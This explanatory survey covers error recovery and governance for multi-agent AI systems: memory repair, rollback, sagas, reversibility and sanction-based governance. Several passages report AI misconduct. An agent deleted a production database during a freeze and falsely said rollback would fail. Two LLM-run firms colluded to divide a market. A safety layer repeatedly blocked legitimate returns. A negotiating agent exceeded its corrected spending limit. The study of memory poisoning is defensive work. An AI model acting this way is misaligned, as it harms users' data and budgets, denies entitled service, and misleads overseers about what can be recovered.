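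In a group, the agents' restored states also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the company restores Scout to a moment before it wrote r3 but leaves Keeper alone. Keeper then holds a note that Scout has no record of sending. The company has to roll back Keeper too, and also Planner if it has read Keeper's table. One agent's rollback can spread this way through the whole group. Checkpoints that cover every agent at the same point avoid this, but the harness has to pause all the agents while it saves.

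Selective repair follows the links and redoes only what depends on the error. A third option is to give a language model the failed run and ask it what to delete and redo.

| | Full rollback | Selective repair | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it undoes | Everything after a checkpoint | Unsupported records downstream of the error | Whatever the model picks |
| What it needs | A clean checkpoint | Accurate links | A capable model that can read the run |
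| Main risk | Losing sound work | Missing an unlogged connection | Overlooking or imagining a connection |
| In the purchasing group | Redoes eight records | Handles six records | Might notice the €6,000 in r8 even without a link |

### Dependency-guided repair of agent memory

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested selective repair against a judging model and several cruder methods. They built 150 cases in which an agent with a long-term memory gives a wrong answer while helping with shopping, travel or customer support. Each case has one of four main types of fault:

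| Fault | Cases | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 42 | Someone planted a wrong value, or the value became corrupted |
| Stale | 34 | An old memory survived a failed update or deletion |
| Wrong user | 34 | The memory belongs to another person |
| Summary drift | 40 | A summary changed a fact |

Every method received a list of the faulty memories, so the test covers repair and not diagnosis.

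The method starts with a graph of what each step read, cited and produced. It follows these links forward from each faulty memory, ignoring steps that merely came later. It keeps any step with *independent support*, meaning a source that the fault hasn't reached. It then deletes the faulty memories, marks unsupported steps as invalid and reruns those that could affect the final answer. If a step relied on a tool result that is now suspect, the agent calls the tool again.

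One rival method wiped the agent's whole memory, another deleted the memories the failed run had used, and a third audited the memory for suspicious entries. A fourth, based on the AgentTrace system, repaired the steps of the run but not the memory. The judging model read a compact version of the run and wrote a repair plan, which the same software carried out. All methods ran on GPT-4o.

| Method | Right answer after repair | Wrong again when reused | Sound memories kept | Tokens per case |
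|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 6,509 |
| Delete memories the run used | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 7,400 |
| Audit the memory | 32.0% | 29.2% | 98.0% | 19,701 |
| Repair the run only | 60.7% | 34.1% | 99.7% | 10,509 |
| Judging model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 28,175 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 12,698 |
| The same, but rerunning nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 55,018 |

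In a single run of each method, dependency-guided repair fixed 128 answers, using less than half as many tokens as the judging model, which fixed 116. For shared memory, the third column matters just as much. It shows how often the answer stayed right when the researchers loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again, counting only cases where the first repair had worked. Multiplying this rate by the success rate of the first repair gives the share of answers that were right and stayed right, which is roughly 63% for dependency-guided repair, 68% for the judging model and 78% for the version that reran nearly everything. Dependency-guided repair is therefore better for fixing one answer, but a company that will keep using the memory may prefer the broader rerun.

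Most of the repeated failures involved stale memories, and 78.1% of the repaired answers in those cases went wrong again. One likely reason is that deleting an outdated fact doesn't add the current one. If a customer switched from economy to business class and the update failed, the repair has to add the new preference as well as delete the old one.

Dependency-guided repair's lead over the judging model also depends on which language model is used. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the judging model fixed 74.0% of answers and dependency-guided repair fixed 73.3%, a difference of one case, though dependency-guided repair had slightly fewer repeat failures (9.1% against 10.8%) and made about a third fewer model calls. With Qwen3.6-27B, dependency-guided repair fixed 66.0% and the judging model 61.3%. In a harder test of 50 tasks, most with several planted faults, dependency-guided repair fixed 68%, repairing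 only the run fixed 54%, and the judging model fixed 26%.

One of the shopping cases closely resembles the purchasing example. A planted memory listed Store C's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended Store B at $66.95. The judging model deleted the false memory but didn't refresh the price comparison, and its answer stayed wrong. Only dependency-guided repair got this case right, by running the comparison again and choosing Store C.

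The support check is lenient because it preserves any step with at least one unaffected source. If Planner had cited both of Scout's notes, the check would keep the decision to buy from X, since r4 is sound. This probably explains why recovery rose slightly, to 88.0%, when the researchers switched the check off. Switching it off also led to more rework and the loss of 1.4% of the sound memories.

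The rule for quarantine has a similar gap. The method quarantines an unsupported memory only if it still contains a specific detail from the fault, such as a number or a date. An unsupported memory such as "X is our cheapest supplier" doesn't contain "€12", so it would stay in use. The benchmark provides little evidence of how much this matters, because the method quarantined no memories in the 150 cases. Nearly all the memories downstream of a fault passed the support check, so the measured state repair consisted mainly of deleting known faults and regenerating what had produced them.

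Wang, Yu and colleagues also assume that the harness has recorded every link, and they didn't measure how quickly the results worsen as links go missing. That measurement would be useful because few real systems keep complete records.

### Dittany: repairing a run before it finishes

The memory study starts after a run has failed, but the system described in *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) checks a group's work as it goes and repairs it before the agents deliver an answer. The system reads the application's code and the user's request, then builds a graph of the results the task needs. Each result must meet certain conditions before other agents may use it. Ordinary code checks conditions such as sums and limits, and a language model checks those that involve meaning.

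When a result fails, Dittany chooses between two kinds of repair. If the agent had everything it needed, an *action-level repair* corrects or repeats only the action that produced the result. If something was missing, a *graph-level repair* adds new steps or changes unfinished ones. Both reuse any result that still meets its conditions.

In the Dittany example, five people want a seven-day trip for at most $3,000. An agent first returns a list of accommodation that breaks off halfway. Its inputs were fine, so Dittany has it try again. Later, another agent combines lodging at $2,880 with transport at $720, and the total is $600 over budget. None of the lodging found is both cheap enough and suitable for a family, so choosing again from the same list won't help. Dittany keeps the route and the transport, adds a new search for lodging, and ends with a trip that costs $2,700.

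Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 30 open-source applications with 300 tasks each. All of them ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Method | Tasks completed correctly | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0% | 318 |
| Reflexion: try again with written feedback | 63.5% | 495 |
| Repeated rollback to earlier checkpoints | 58.2% | 431 |
| SupervisorAgent: a second agent gives guidance | 48.4% | 495 |
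| AgentTether: diagnose the run, then redo it | 50.4% | 451 |
| Dittany, action-level repair only | 52.5% | 326 |
| Dittany, graph-level repair only | 69.2% | 451 |
| Dittany, both | 84.8% | 375 |

Repeated rollback used 36% more tokens than no repair and completed almost no extra tasks. Returning to an earlier state doesn't supply a missing fact, and the agents may well repeat the same mistake. Action-level repair alone did worse than no repair, which suggests that correcting one step without adjusting the rest of the plan can do harm.

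Part of Dittany's lead comes from its checks. In a stock-analysis application, 279 of the unrepaired reports lacked a correct figure for volatility. Dittany fixed 276 of them and Reflexion fixed four. Dittany had a check for that figure, whereas the other systems detected problems in their own ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the repairs. Dittany also did worse than Reflexion on applications built with LangGraph (77% against 86%) and worse than SupervisorAgent on those built with OpenAI's toolkit (70% against 78%). Some of the token counts are estimates.

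Dittany also missed about a fifth of the runs that contained failures, and about one alarm in eight was false. It failed 431 tasks that the applications had completed correctly without it. For the purchasing group, whether the error was caught would depend on the conditions. A check that compared Scout's note with X's page would catch "X €12", while one that only required a price in euros would let it through.

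### Rolling back to the right point

An agent on a long task may reach a dead end even when none of its records is false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents *rollback-induced reflection* for this situation. The system saves a checkpoint before every action and must then decide when to go back, how far, and what to remember.

The agent can ask for a rollback, but a separate reviewer decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also inspects the run on a schedule, because an agent may not notice that it is stuck. After each inspection, the reviewer scores how urgent the next one is, from 0 to 1:

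**steps until the next review = shortest gap + (1 − urgency) × (longest gap − shortest gap)**

With the default gaps of 4 and 8 steps, an urgency of 0.75 means another review after 5 steps.

To decide how far to go back, a model first picks the stretch of the run that probably caused the trouble. It then compares the checkpoints within that stretch and chooses the latest one without the obstacle. In the purchasing group, this is the checkpoint before r3. A checkpoint just before the decision r6 would be too late, because the table would still contain the wrong price.

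The researchers tested this method with single agents on household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web searches and other tools. On average across the three, it beat the best competing method by 3.1 points with Qwen3-14B, 6.6 with DeepSeek-V3 and 3.0 with Qwen3.8-27B. It rolled back only about once per task in the science experiments.

Those experiments also measured the effects of rollback and reflection separately. With DeepSeek-V3, the agent succeeded in 67.9% of tasks with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback only, 70.5% with reflection only and 76.8% with both. Careless rollback can lower success rates. An earlier method, GA-Rollback, rolled back about three times per task in the science experiments, and its average success across the three benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3 was 47.7%, compared with 62.9% for an agent that never rolled back.

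### What an agent should remember afterwards

An agent that forgets everything may repeat its mistake, and one that remembers everything may believe things that the rollback has made untrue. Yu and colleagues therefore keep a separate memory outside the checkpoints. It has four parts, which might look like this for the purchasing group:

| What to keep | Example |
|---|---|
| The goal | Buy 500 boxes from the cheaper supplier |
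| Reusable facts about the environment | X's page lists €21 a box |
| Past attempts, as history | In the first attempt, Planner chose X |
| Why the last attempt failed | Scout swapped two digits in X's price |

The memory leaves out the agent's current state. The rollback made "The price table is complete" false, so the agent has to get such facts from the restored files. The lesson should also be no broader than the evidence. If the agent recorded "X's prices can't be trusted", it might reject X next month even if X is cheaper.

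A company needs to add a list of outside actions that are still in force, which was unnecessary in the simulated tests. Without a reminder that X still has order r7, Buyer might order another 500 boxes.

It is less clear whether the agent should see its failed output again. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried showing it again in *COCO*, using groups of small models. COCO saves each monitored agent's state and instructions before the agent acts. A monitor checks the output in the background, and if it detects an error with high confidence, COCO restores the agent and adds a *correction patch* to its instructions. The patch contains the diagnosis, guidance for the new attempt and the failed output as an example of what to avoid. The agent gets only one round of correction, so that it and the monitor can't keep reversing each other's changes.

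When Llama-3.1-8B monitored Qwen3-8B, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 69.9% to 74.4%, which Liang and colleagues report as a 6.5% gain relative to the original score. The time per mathematics problem hardly changed, at 15.0 seconds compared with 15.6. When Qwen3-8B monitored itself, the average score was nearly the same, but each mathematics problem took 22.7 seconds. When Llama monitored itself, the relative gain was only 0.6%.

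Reflecting on the failed output contributed little. On mathematics and programming problems, adding it lowered the score from 69.0% to 68.3%. The researchers suspect that the old error confused the model. When the model also reasoned step by step, reflection raised the score from 71.5% to 72.2%, with all the gain on programming. These differences are small and come from small models, but they suggest caution. A safer note for Scout would omit the wrong price: "The last price for X was wrong, so read the page again."

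Because COCO checks for errors in the background, the other agents keep working while the monitor reads. They may build on an error before COCO corrects it, which wastes that work. For Buyer, the check has to finish before the order goes out.

### Why a rerun may give a different result

Selective repair assumes that an agent given corrected inputs will redo its work properly and change little else. Language models don't guarantee this. They usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but Sun and colleagues warn that repeated calls to a remote model can still produce different outputs.

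Part of the reason is that computers round as they calculate, so the order of operations affects the result. A typical program adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair it adds first. A provider's servers may change the order as they process different customers' requests together. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too. The provider may also have updated the model since the first run, and web pages and tool results may have changed.

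The harness should therefore restore the saved text of any record that is still valid, rather than ask an agent to write it again. When an agent does redo something, the harness has to compare the new version with the old, because even a sensible change can break later work. For example, if Keeper's new table listed prices per pallet, Planner's old calculation would no longer work with it.

One successful test isn't enough to show that the agents can safely resume. If the repaired group still chose the wrong supplier one time in five, it would pass a single test 80% of the time, but it would pass all of ten independent tests only about 11% of the time.

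## Undoing actions outside the system

Repairing the company's own records doesn't remove order r7 from supplier X's system. A checkpoint covers only what the company controls, so restoring one can't take an email out of someone's inbox, return a payment or make a reader forget a secret.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of effects to deal with. In the purchasing group, the list for r3 has one order to cancel and two documents that people may have read.

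### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is *reversible* if a later action can restore the earlier state. It is *compensable* if a later action can only offset its effects, usually with some loss, and *irreversible* if even that is impossible.

| Class | Example | Safeguard beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Keeper changes the price table | Staging: make the change in a draft or test copy first, and keep the old version |
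| Compensable | Buyer places an order that X will cancel for a fee | Confirmation of the terms, including the fee and the deadline, and a delay if possible |
| Irreversible | Buyer tells X the most the company would pay | Approval by a person |

An action's class depends on its details. Leaking a password is compensable because the company can replace it, but leaking a customer's address is not. The class can also change over time. X might cancel an order for free until noon, charge a fee until the boxes ship, and refuse after that. The harness should therefore look up the class just before the action goes out, and save any deadline for undoing it.

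Delaying an action can make it safer. If the harness holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, anyone who spots a mistake in that time can delete the message. This helps only if a person or program checks the messages during those ten minutes.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar classification, with a middle class for actions that can be only partly compensated. A company would classify actions when it writes its policies, and would require explicit authorisation for those it couldn't compensate.

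### Looking for a way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a system that blocks an action unless it can find a way to undo it. For each tool, a person first writes down which other tool reverses or offsets its effects, and under what conditions. Before an agent changes anything, the system searches these notes for a sequence of undoing steps and scores each one:

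**score = confidence in the note × (1 − loss)**

The person also sets the confidence and the loss in advance. If they were fully confident about X's cancellation terms and set the loss at 0.1 for a 10% fee, cancelling an order would score 0.9. Irreversible actions score 0. A sequence's score is the lowest score in it, and the system blocks any sequence below 0.8. The system doesn't test the undoing steps, so a passing score doesn't prove they would work.

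The researchers tested this on τ²-bench, a later version of the τ-bench customer-service tasks, with six models in three domains. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five did worse on retail tasks. A likely reason is that the system blocked legitimate requests. With one model, it blocked returns of delivered goods 150 times.

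The airline gains may come from caution alone. With Qwen3-8B, a cut-down version that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the system prevented, and nobody labelled which of the blocked actions would have been harmful. For now, this kind of list is probably more useful for deciding which actions need approval than for refusing them automatically.

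### An agent's word on what is recoverable

An incident from July 2025 suggests that asking the agent whether it can undo an action is risky, even though it would be easier. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

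The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post, where he wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback did work. Fortune describes the recovery as manual. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which states that a rollback also covers database changes.

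Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. The evidence that the agent made a false claim about the rollback comes mainly from Lemkin's posts, which all three outlets used, so their reports don't independently confirm it. It is unclear from these accounts whether the agent invented its answer or lacked information about the rollback feature.

In this case the agent was too pessimistic. A user who believed it might have given up on the data, or overwritten a good backup while rebuilding the database. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly says it can undo a deletion removes the main reason to stop it from deleting. One incident can't show how often agents are wrong about this, but it is easy to check. Before an agent gets access to a database, someone can restore a backup to a separate database and count the records.

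The freeze was only an instruction, and by Lemkin's account the agent broke another one on 20 July. Replit responded in part by automatically separating test databases from live ones, which protects the live data whatever the agent does.

### Sagas

Database researchers have worked on a similar problem. A database transaction normally either completes in full or leaves no trace, but a long one can tie up resources and delay shorter jobs. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones so that other work can run between them. The system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating steps make up for the part already done.

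Call the steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and their compensations *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs *C*ⱼ₋₁, then *C*ⱼ₋₂, and so on back to *C*₁. If the group bought from Y, the saga might look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | Set aside money in the budget | *C*₁: release the money |
| *T*₂ | Order 500 boxes from Y | *C*₂: cancel the order |
| *T*₃ | Book a van to collect them | *C*₃: cancel the van |

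If no van is available, *T*₃ fails, so the harness works backwards, cancelling the order and then releasing the money. If it released the money first, another agent could spend it before Y charged a cancellation fee.

Others can see and act on the completed steps of a saga before the whole saga finishes. Once Buyer has placed the order, Y may start packing and Reporter may mention the purchase in a summary. The compensation cancels the order, but someone still has to correct the summary. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* adds that when several agents act at once, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

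### Sagas for AI agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied this pattern to groups of language-model agents. In its main design example, the agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, and the user approves the plan. The system then books the flight out, a hotel, a train, a second hotel and the flight home. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones that depend on it and replans that part of the trip. It stores confirmation numbers, cancellation terms and deadlines outside the agents' contexts, because an agent may forget them in a long conversation.

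The tests used four planning problems about a family dinner and a wedding, with no real bookings. In one, a wedding guest called Pat reached the airport at 12:40, and a traffic alert came at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had Pat set off for the airport after the alert. This mistake is a good argument for keeping a log of completed actions that agents can't rewrite. The tests provide little evidence about whether cancellations would succeed with real airlines and hotels.

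Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, moved recovery out of the planning model. RAC logs every tool call. When one fails, ordinary software first retries it if the error looks temporary, then prompts a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it runs the compensations in reverse order and reports what happened to the agent. The developer or the tool's description can specify the compensations; otherwise a language model suggests them.

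The researchers wrote three tests with failures that the task description didn't mention, and ran each three times per method. The table shows the number of successes.

| Test | Model | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines break down for good | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
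| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flight test is the most relevant, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. No method passed it with GPT-5.4, the stronger model, and Perera and colleagues suspect hallucinations were the cause. Each test was run only three times, so small differences mean little. The researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so its results are for their repaired version.

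Recovery can itself get out of control. When the researchers removed the limits on SagaLLM in the second test, it went through ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. With real suppliers, many of those compensations could have incurred a fee, so a harness should cap the number of compensations as well as purchases.

RAC has a different weakness. If it can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. It could therefore treat a sent email as harmless, even though the missing compensation is a reason for more caution. A safer default is to treat any unlisted action as irreversible and ask a person before taking it.

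### Repeated actions and failed compensations

Suppose X accepts an order but its confirmation gets lost. Buyer can't tell this apart from an order that never arrived. If Buyer tries again, X may ship 1,000 boxes.

The usual solution is to give the order an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. X saves the identifier with the result, and if it arrives again, X returns the saved result without creating a new order. The harness has to assign the identifier, because a model that rewrites the order may write a new identifier. The harness should also store the identifier outside the checkpoints, so that a rollback doesn't erase it.

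This works only if X's system supports it. Otherwise, the harness should check with X whether the order exists before trying again. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for controlling what agents may do, offers no general guarantee that an outside action will happen exactly once. According to its review of earlier systems, their guarantees also depend on specific mechanisms.

Compensations need the same protection, since a repeated refund pays the customer twice. They can also fail if X's website is down, the deadline has passed, or Buyer is no longer allowed to act. In *Agent libOS*, a compensation needs its own authorisation, so if the company withdraws all of Buyer's permissions after discovering the error, it should give someone else permission to cancel r7.

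In RAC's published procedure, a failed compensation ends the rollback and produces an error report for the user. Any earlier steps stay in force until someone deals with them. A harness could instead continue with the compensations that don't depend on the failed one. It should also keep a list of what is outstanding, with the nearest deadline first, and pass it to a person.

### Whether to cancel r7

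A compensation can be possible but not worthwhile. Keeping r7 costs the company €10,500. Buying from Y costs €9,000 plus X's cancellation fee, so cancelling saves money only if the fee is below €1,500, or about 14.3% of the order's price.

| Choice | Boxes | Cancellation fee | Total | Compared with keeping r7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the order | €10,500 | – | €10,500 | – |
| Cancel, 10% fee | €9,000 | €1,050 | €10,050 | €450 less |
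| Cancel, 15% fee | €9,000 | €1,575 | €10,575 | €75 more |

Even with the 10% fee, other costs could outweigh the saving. If Y delivers a week later and the delay costs the company more than €450, the company should keep the order.

The sequence also matters. If Buyer orders from Y first and X then refuses to cancel, the company will have 1,000 boxes for €19,500. If Buyer cancels first and Y has sold out, the company will have none. Buyer should first ask Y to hold the price and the stock for a day, then cancel with X, wait for written confirmation, and only then order from Y.

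The company also owes a correction to everyone who read the forecast r8 or the summary r9. The forecast was €6,000, and the true cost will be more than €4,000 higher whether or not the company cancels. Someone in finance may already have promised the difference to another project.

The company should immediately send a notice telling readers not to rely on the €6,000. It can send a second with the final figure, including any fee, once X has replied. In both notices, it should ask whether anyone has already acted on the old figure. It should also ask readers to pass the notices on, because the harness can list the people it sent the documents to but not those who received a forwarded copy. The company has to send these notices whether it keeps or cancels, so they don't affect the comparison between the two.

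### Deals between organisations

A company can't reverse a commitment alone once another organisation has acted on it. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that negotiates for server hardware in an online marketplace. The buyer authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Server maintenance stretches the negotiation over several days, during which the buyer realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes a deal above the new one.

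The agent could have avoided this by checking its limit again just before committing. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before they commit. The two statements would probably have matched here, because the agents agreed on the price. Stating the terms would have helped only if a person had read the statements or a program had compared the price with the current limit.

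A clearance period gives the buyer's staff a chance to stop a deal before it becomes final, if someone hears about it in time. Meanwhile, the seller must hold the stock without knowing whether the sale will stand, so a marketplace might reserve clearance periods for large orders.

Without a clearance period, the buyer has to rely on the marketplace's dispute procedure. The buyer can show when it lowered the limit, but the seller can reply that it couldn't see the change. Both may be telling the truth, so the marketplace's rules should settle in advance who bears the loss.

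A dispute procedure can return money, but it can't make disclosed information secret again. Reid and colleagues suggest giving the agent placeholders instead of sensitive data, such as a label in place of a customer's date of birth. Separate software then inserts the real values, but only in fields that the recipient may see. This works well for names, dates and account numbers, but less well for the maximum price the company would pay, because the agent needs that figure to negotiate.

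## Making and enforcing rules among agents

A group of agents needs rules before anything fails, and someone with the authority to apply them. Suppose someone notices the wrong price at 10:00, and Buyer will place its order at 10:05. If nobody has decided who may stop Buyer, the order will probably go out while people discuss the problem.

### Who decides what

The purchasing company might assign six powers as follows under each tier of governance.

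| Decision | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits agents? | The IT department | A shared marketplace, under criteria its members agreed | Each company chooses whom it deals with |
| Who writes the rules? | The company | The members, by an agreed voting procedure | The two sides of each deal |
| Who monitors? | Staff who don't run the purchasing agents | The marketplace, and each member for its own agents | Each side, for what it can see |
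| Who orders a stop or rollback? | Anyone in purchasing can stop an agent; IT can roll back | Each member for its own agents; the marketplace for shared services | Each side, for its own agents only |
| Who judges disputes? | A manager outside purchasing and IT | An arbitrator named in the members' agreement | A court, or an arbitrator both sides accepted beforehand |
| Who hears appeals? | A more senior manager | A second arbitrator with no ties to either side | Whoever the contract or the law provides |

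More people should be able to stop an agent than to roll back its work or restart it. A needless stop delays an order by a few minutes, but a needless rollback destroys sound work, and a hasty restart may repeat the failure. Under open governance, the company can't stop X's agent, only prevent Buyer from dealing with it.

Some rules need protection from the agents they bind. In the purchasing group, the €12,000 spending limit would offer no protection if Planner could raise it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a set of higher rules that bind every agent, whoever built it, and control how the ordinary rules may change. Amending the higher rules takes a more demanding procedure, and software separate from the agents enforces them. Such rules might let Planner choose which suppliers to compare, let the head of purchasing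 change the spending limit, and let only the board change who sets limits.

Under open governance, nobody may hold many of these powers. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an ecosystem of independently run agents. More than 770,000 of these agents had registered on the social network Moltbook. The paper used a checklist of 64 functions derived from Talcott Parsons's sociology and found public evidence for at most 19% of them. The ecosystem had technical infrastructure but almost no active governance. The percentage depends heavily on a checklist that comes from a theory of human societies, so the general finding that little governance existed is more reliable than the exact figure.

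### Making a violation impossible or punishing it

Researchers worked on rules for agents long before language models. An *electronic institution* is a machine-readable set of roles and rules, with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. Ghoroghi traces this design to Esteva and colleagues (2001). The agents interact through the software, so it doesn't need access to their internal workings. For instance, it might let Buyer send an order only after a registered supplier has sent a quotation.

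*Regimentation* makes violations impossible, while *enforcement* detects and punishes them. A gateway that refuses every order above €12,000 regiments the spending limit. If the gateway let such an order through and the company then withdrew Buyer's right to place orders, the company would be enforcing the limit.

Regimentation works well for rules that software can check before an action, especially an irreversible one. It works less well for a rule such as "choose the cheaper supplier", because the gateway would need the true prices, or for a ban on collusion, which may become visible only over many transactions. The gateway can also block actions that it should allow. If both suppliers raised their prices to €25 a box, it would refuse an order that the company needed. Ghoroghi wants a simulation of a building to check agents' commands before equipment carries them out, but accepts that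 the simulation can be wrong. The checker should therefore report its uncertainty and the reasons for its decisions, and allow appeals.

### Ostrom's principles as program rules

Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Her principles for lasting institutions cover matters such as membership, monitoring, graduated sanctions and conflict resolution. Ghoroghi reports that Pitt and colleagues (2012) showed that these principles can be written as logical axioms that an electronic institution applies.

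Shared memory is like a common fishery in that every agent benefits from it and any agent can spoil it for the rest. The following rules are invented for the purchasing group and are not Pitt and colleagues' axioms.

| Principle | A rule that software could apply |
|---|---|
| Membership | Only an agent with a current identifier may write to the price table |
| Monitoring | The harness compares one price in 20 with the supplier's page |
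| Graduated sanctions | A first wrong price brings a warning; after a third in a month, every entry waits for a check |
| Conflict resolution | The agent's operator may ask for a second check within a day |

### The governance graph

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, developed this tradition into the *governance graph*, a public map of every standing an agent can have and every permitted move between them. A *state* is the agent's current standing, which determines what it may do. A *transition* is a move to another state. A *detection signal* is observable evidence that triggers the move, and a *sanction* is the cost that comes with it. In symbols:

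**next state = *δ*(current state, signal)**

A constructed graph for Scout might look like this:

| Current state | Signal | Next state | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | One wrong price | Warning | The harness notifies Scout's operator |
| Warning | Another wrong price within 30 days | Restricted | Each of Scout's notes waits for a check |
| Restricted | Another wrong price within 30 days | Suspended | Scout can't write to shared memory |
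| Warning or Restricted | 50 correct notes in a row | Active | Scout regains full access |

A program called the Oracle looks for signals, and another called the Controller applies the transitions. Both follow a *manifest*, a published file of rules. Each rule specifies whom it covers, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a prompt usually tells an agent what to do without attaching a consequence for doing something else.

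A graph with more states allows a more proportionate response, but someone has to set more thresholds and durations. By the researchers' rough count, a graph with two states needs about three such settings, and one with four needs at least 18.

### An experiment on collusion

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Two simulated firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't exchange messages, but both could see the market's history. They could still collude by dividing the market, each specializing in a different product.

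The researchers compared three regimes. Under the ungoverned regime, firms received no rules against collusion. Under the "constitutional" regime, the prompt banned collusion in writing but set no penalties. Under the "institutional" regime, a graph defined how a firm could move from Active to Warning, Fined and Suspended. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm couldn't produce anything for a fixed period. Firms could regain good standing by spreading their production across both products.

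The design rests on a condition for deterrence:

***p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from collusion**

Here *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, and *S* is what the sanction costs the firm. If collusion earns an extra $100 and has a 25% chance of leading to a sanction, the sanction must cost at least $400. The published formula uses the profit from one round but the chance of detection over a whole monitoring period. If the period lasts five rounds and the firm gains $100 in each, it gains $500 in total, so the sanction should cost at least $2,000.

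Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how much more divided each market was than it would be if each firm made its most profitable response to the other.

| Result | Ungoverned | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
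| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph lowered the average collusion score in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it (3.60 against 2.93). The graph still intervened often, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 90 runs. Only nine runs needed no action.

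These results are good evidence that fines and notices can change how models divide a market, but weaker evidence that they restore competition. The Oracle checked for concentration and specialisation, and the collusion score measured the same two things. If both firms had cut their output of both products equally, prices would have risen while the score stayed low. The lower profits don't prove that competition returned, because they may be partly due to the fines.

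The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. In every round, each firm received a notice that gave its status and advised it to diversify, whereas the written ban gave no feedback. The Oracle could see exactly what each firm had produced, so it never had to work out which agent was responsible, which is often the hardest part in the purchasing group.

### Törnberg's seven principles

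In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that the same agents can produce very different results under different rules. He draws seven principles from the social sciences and applies them to research by AI agents.

| Principle | How it might apply to scientific research |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal provision of collective goods | Operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review others |
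| Accountable and contestable authority | Editors keep their role only if they perform well, and decisions are open to appeal |
| Functional differentiation | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound separately from how much attention it deserves |
| Epistemic pluralism and independence | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and record their verdicts before seeing others' |
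| Institutionalised criticism and correction | Replications earn rewards, and corrections reach later papers that rely on the error |
| Human direction and delegated autonomy | People set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose their methods |
| Institutional learning and adaptation | People compare the effects of different rules and revise them |

Some of these principles conflict. Openness helps outsiders challenge a decision, but it can also help agents coordinate without permission. Editors who keep their role by performing well may become cautious or favour reviewers who agree with them.

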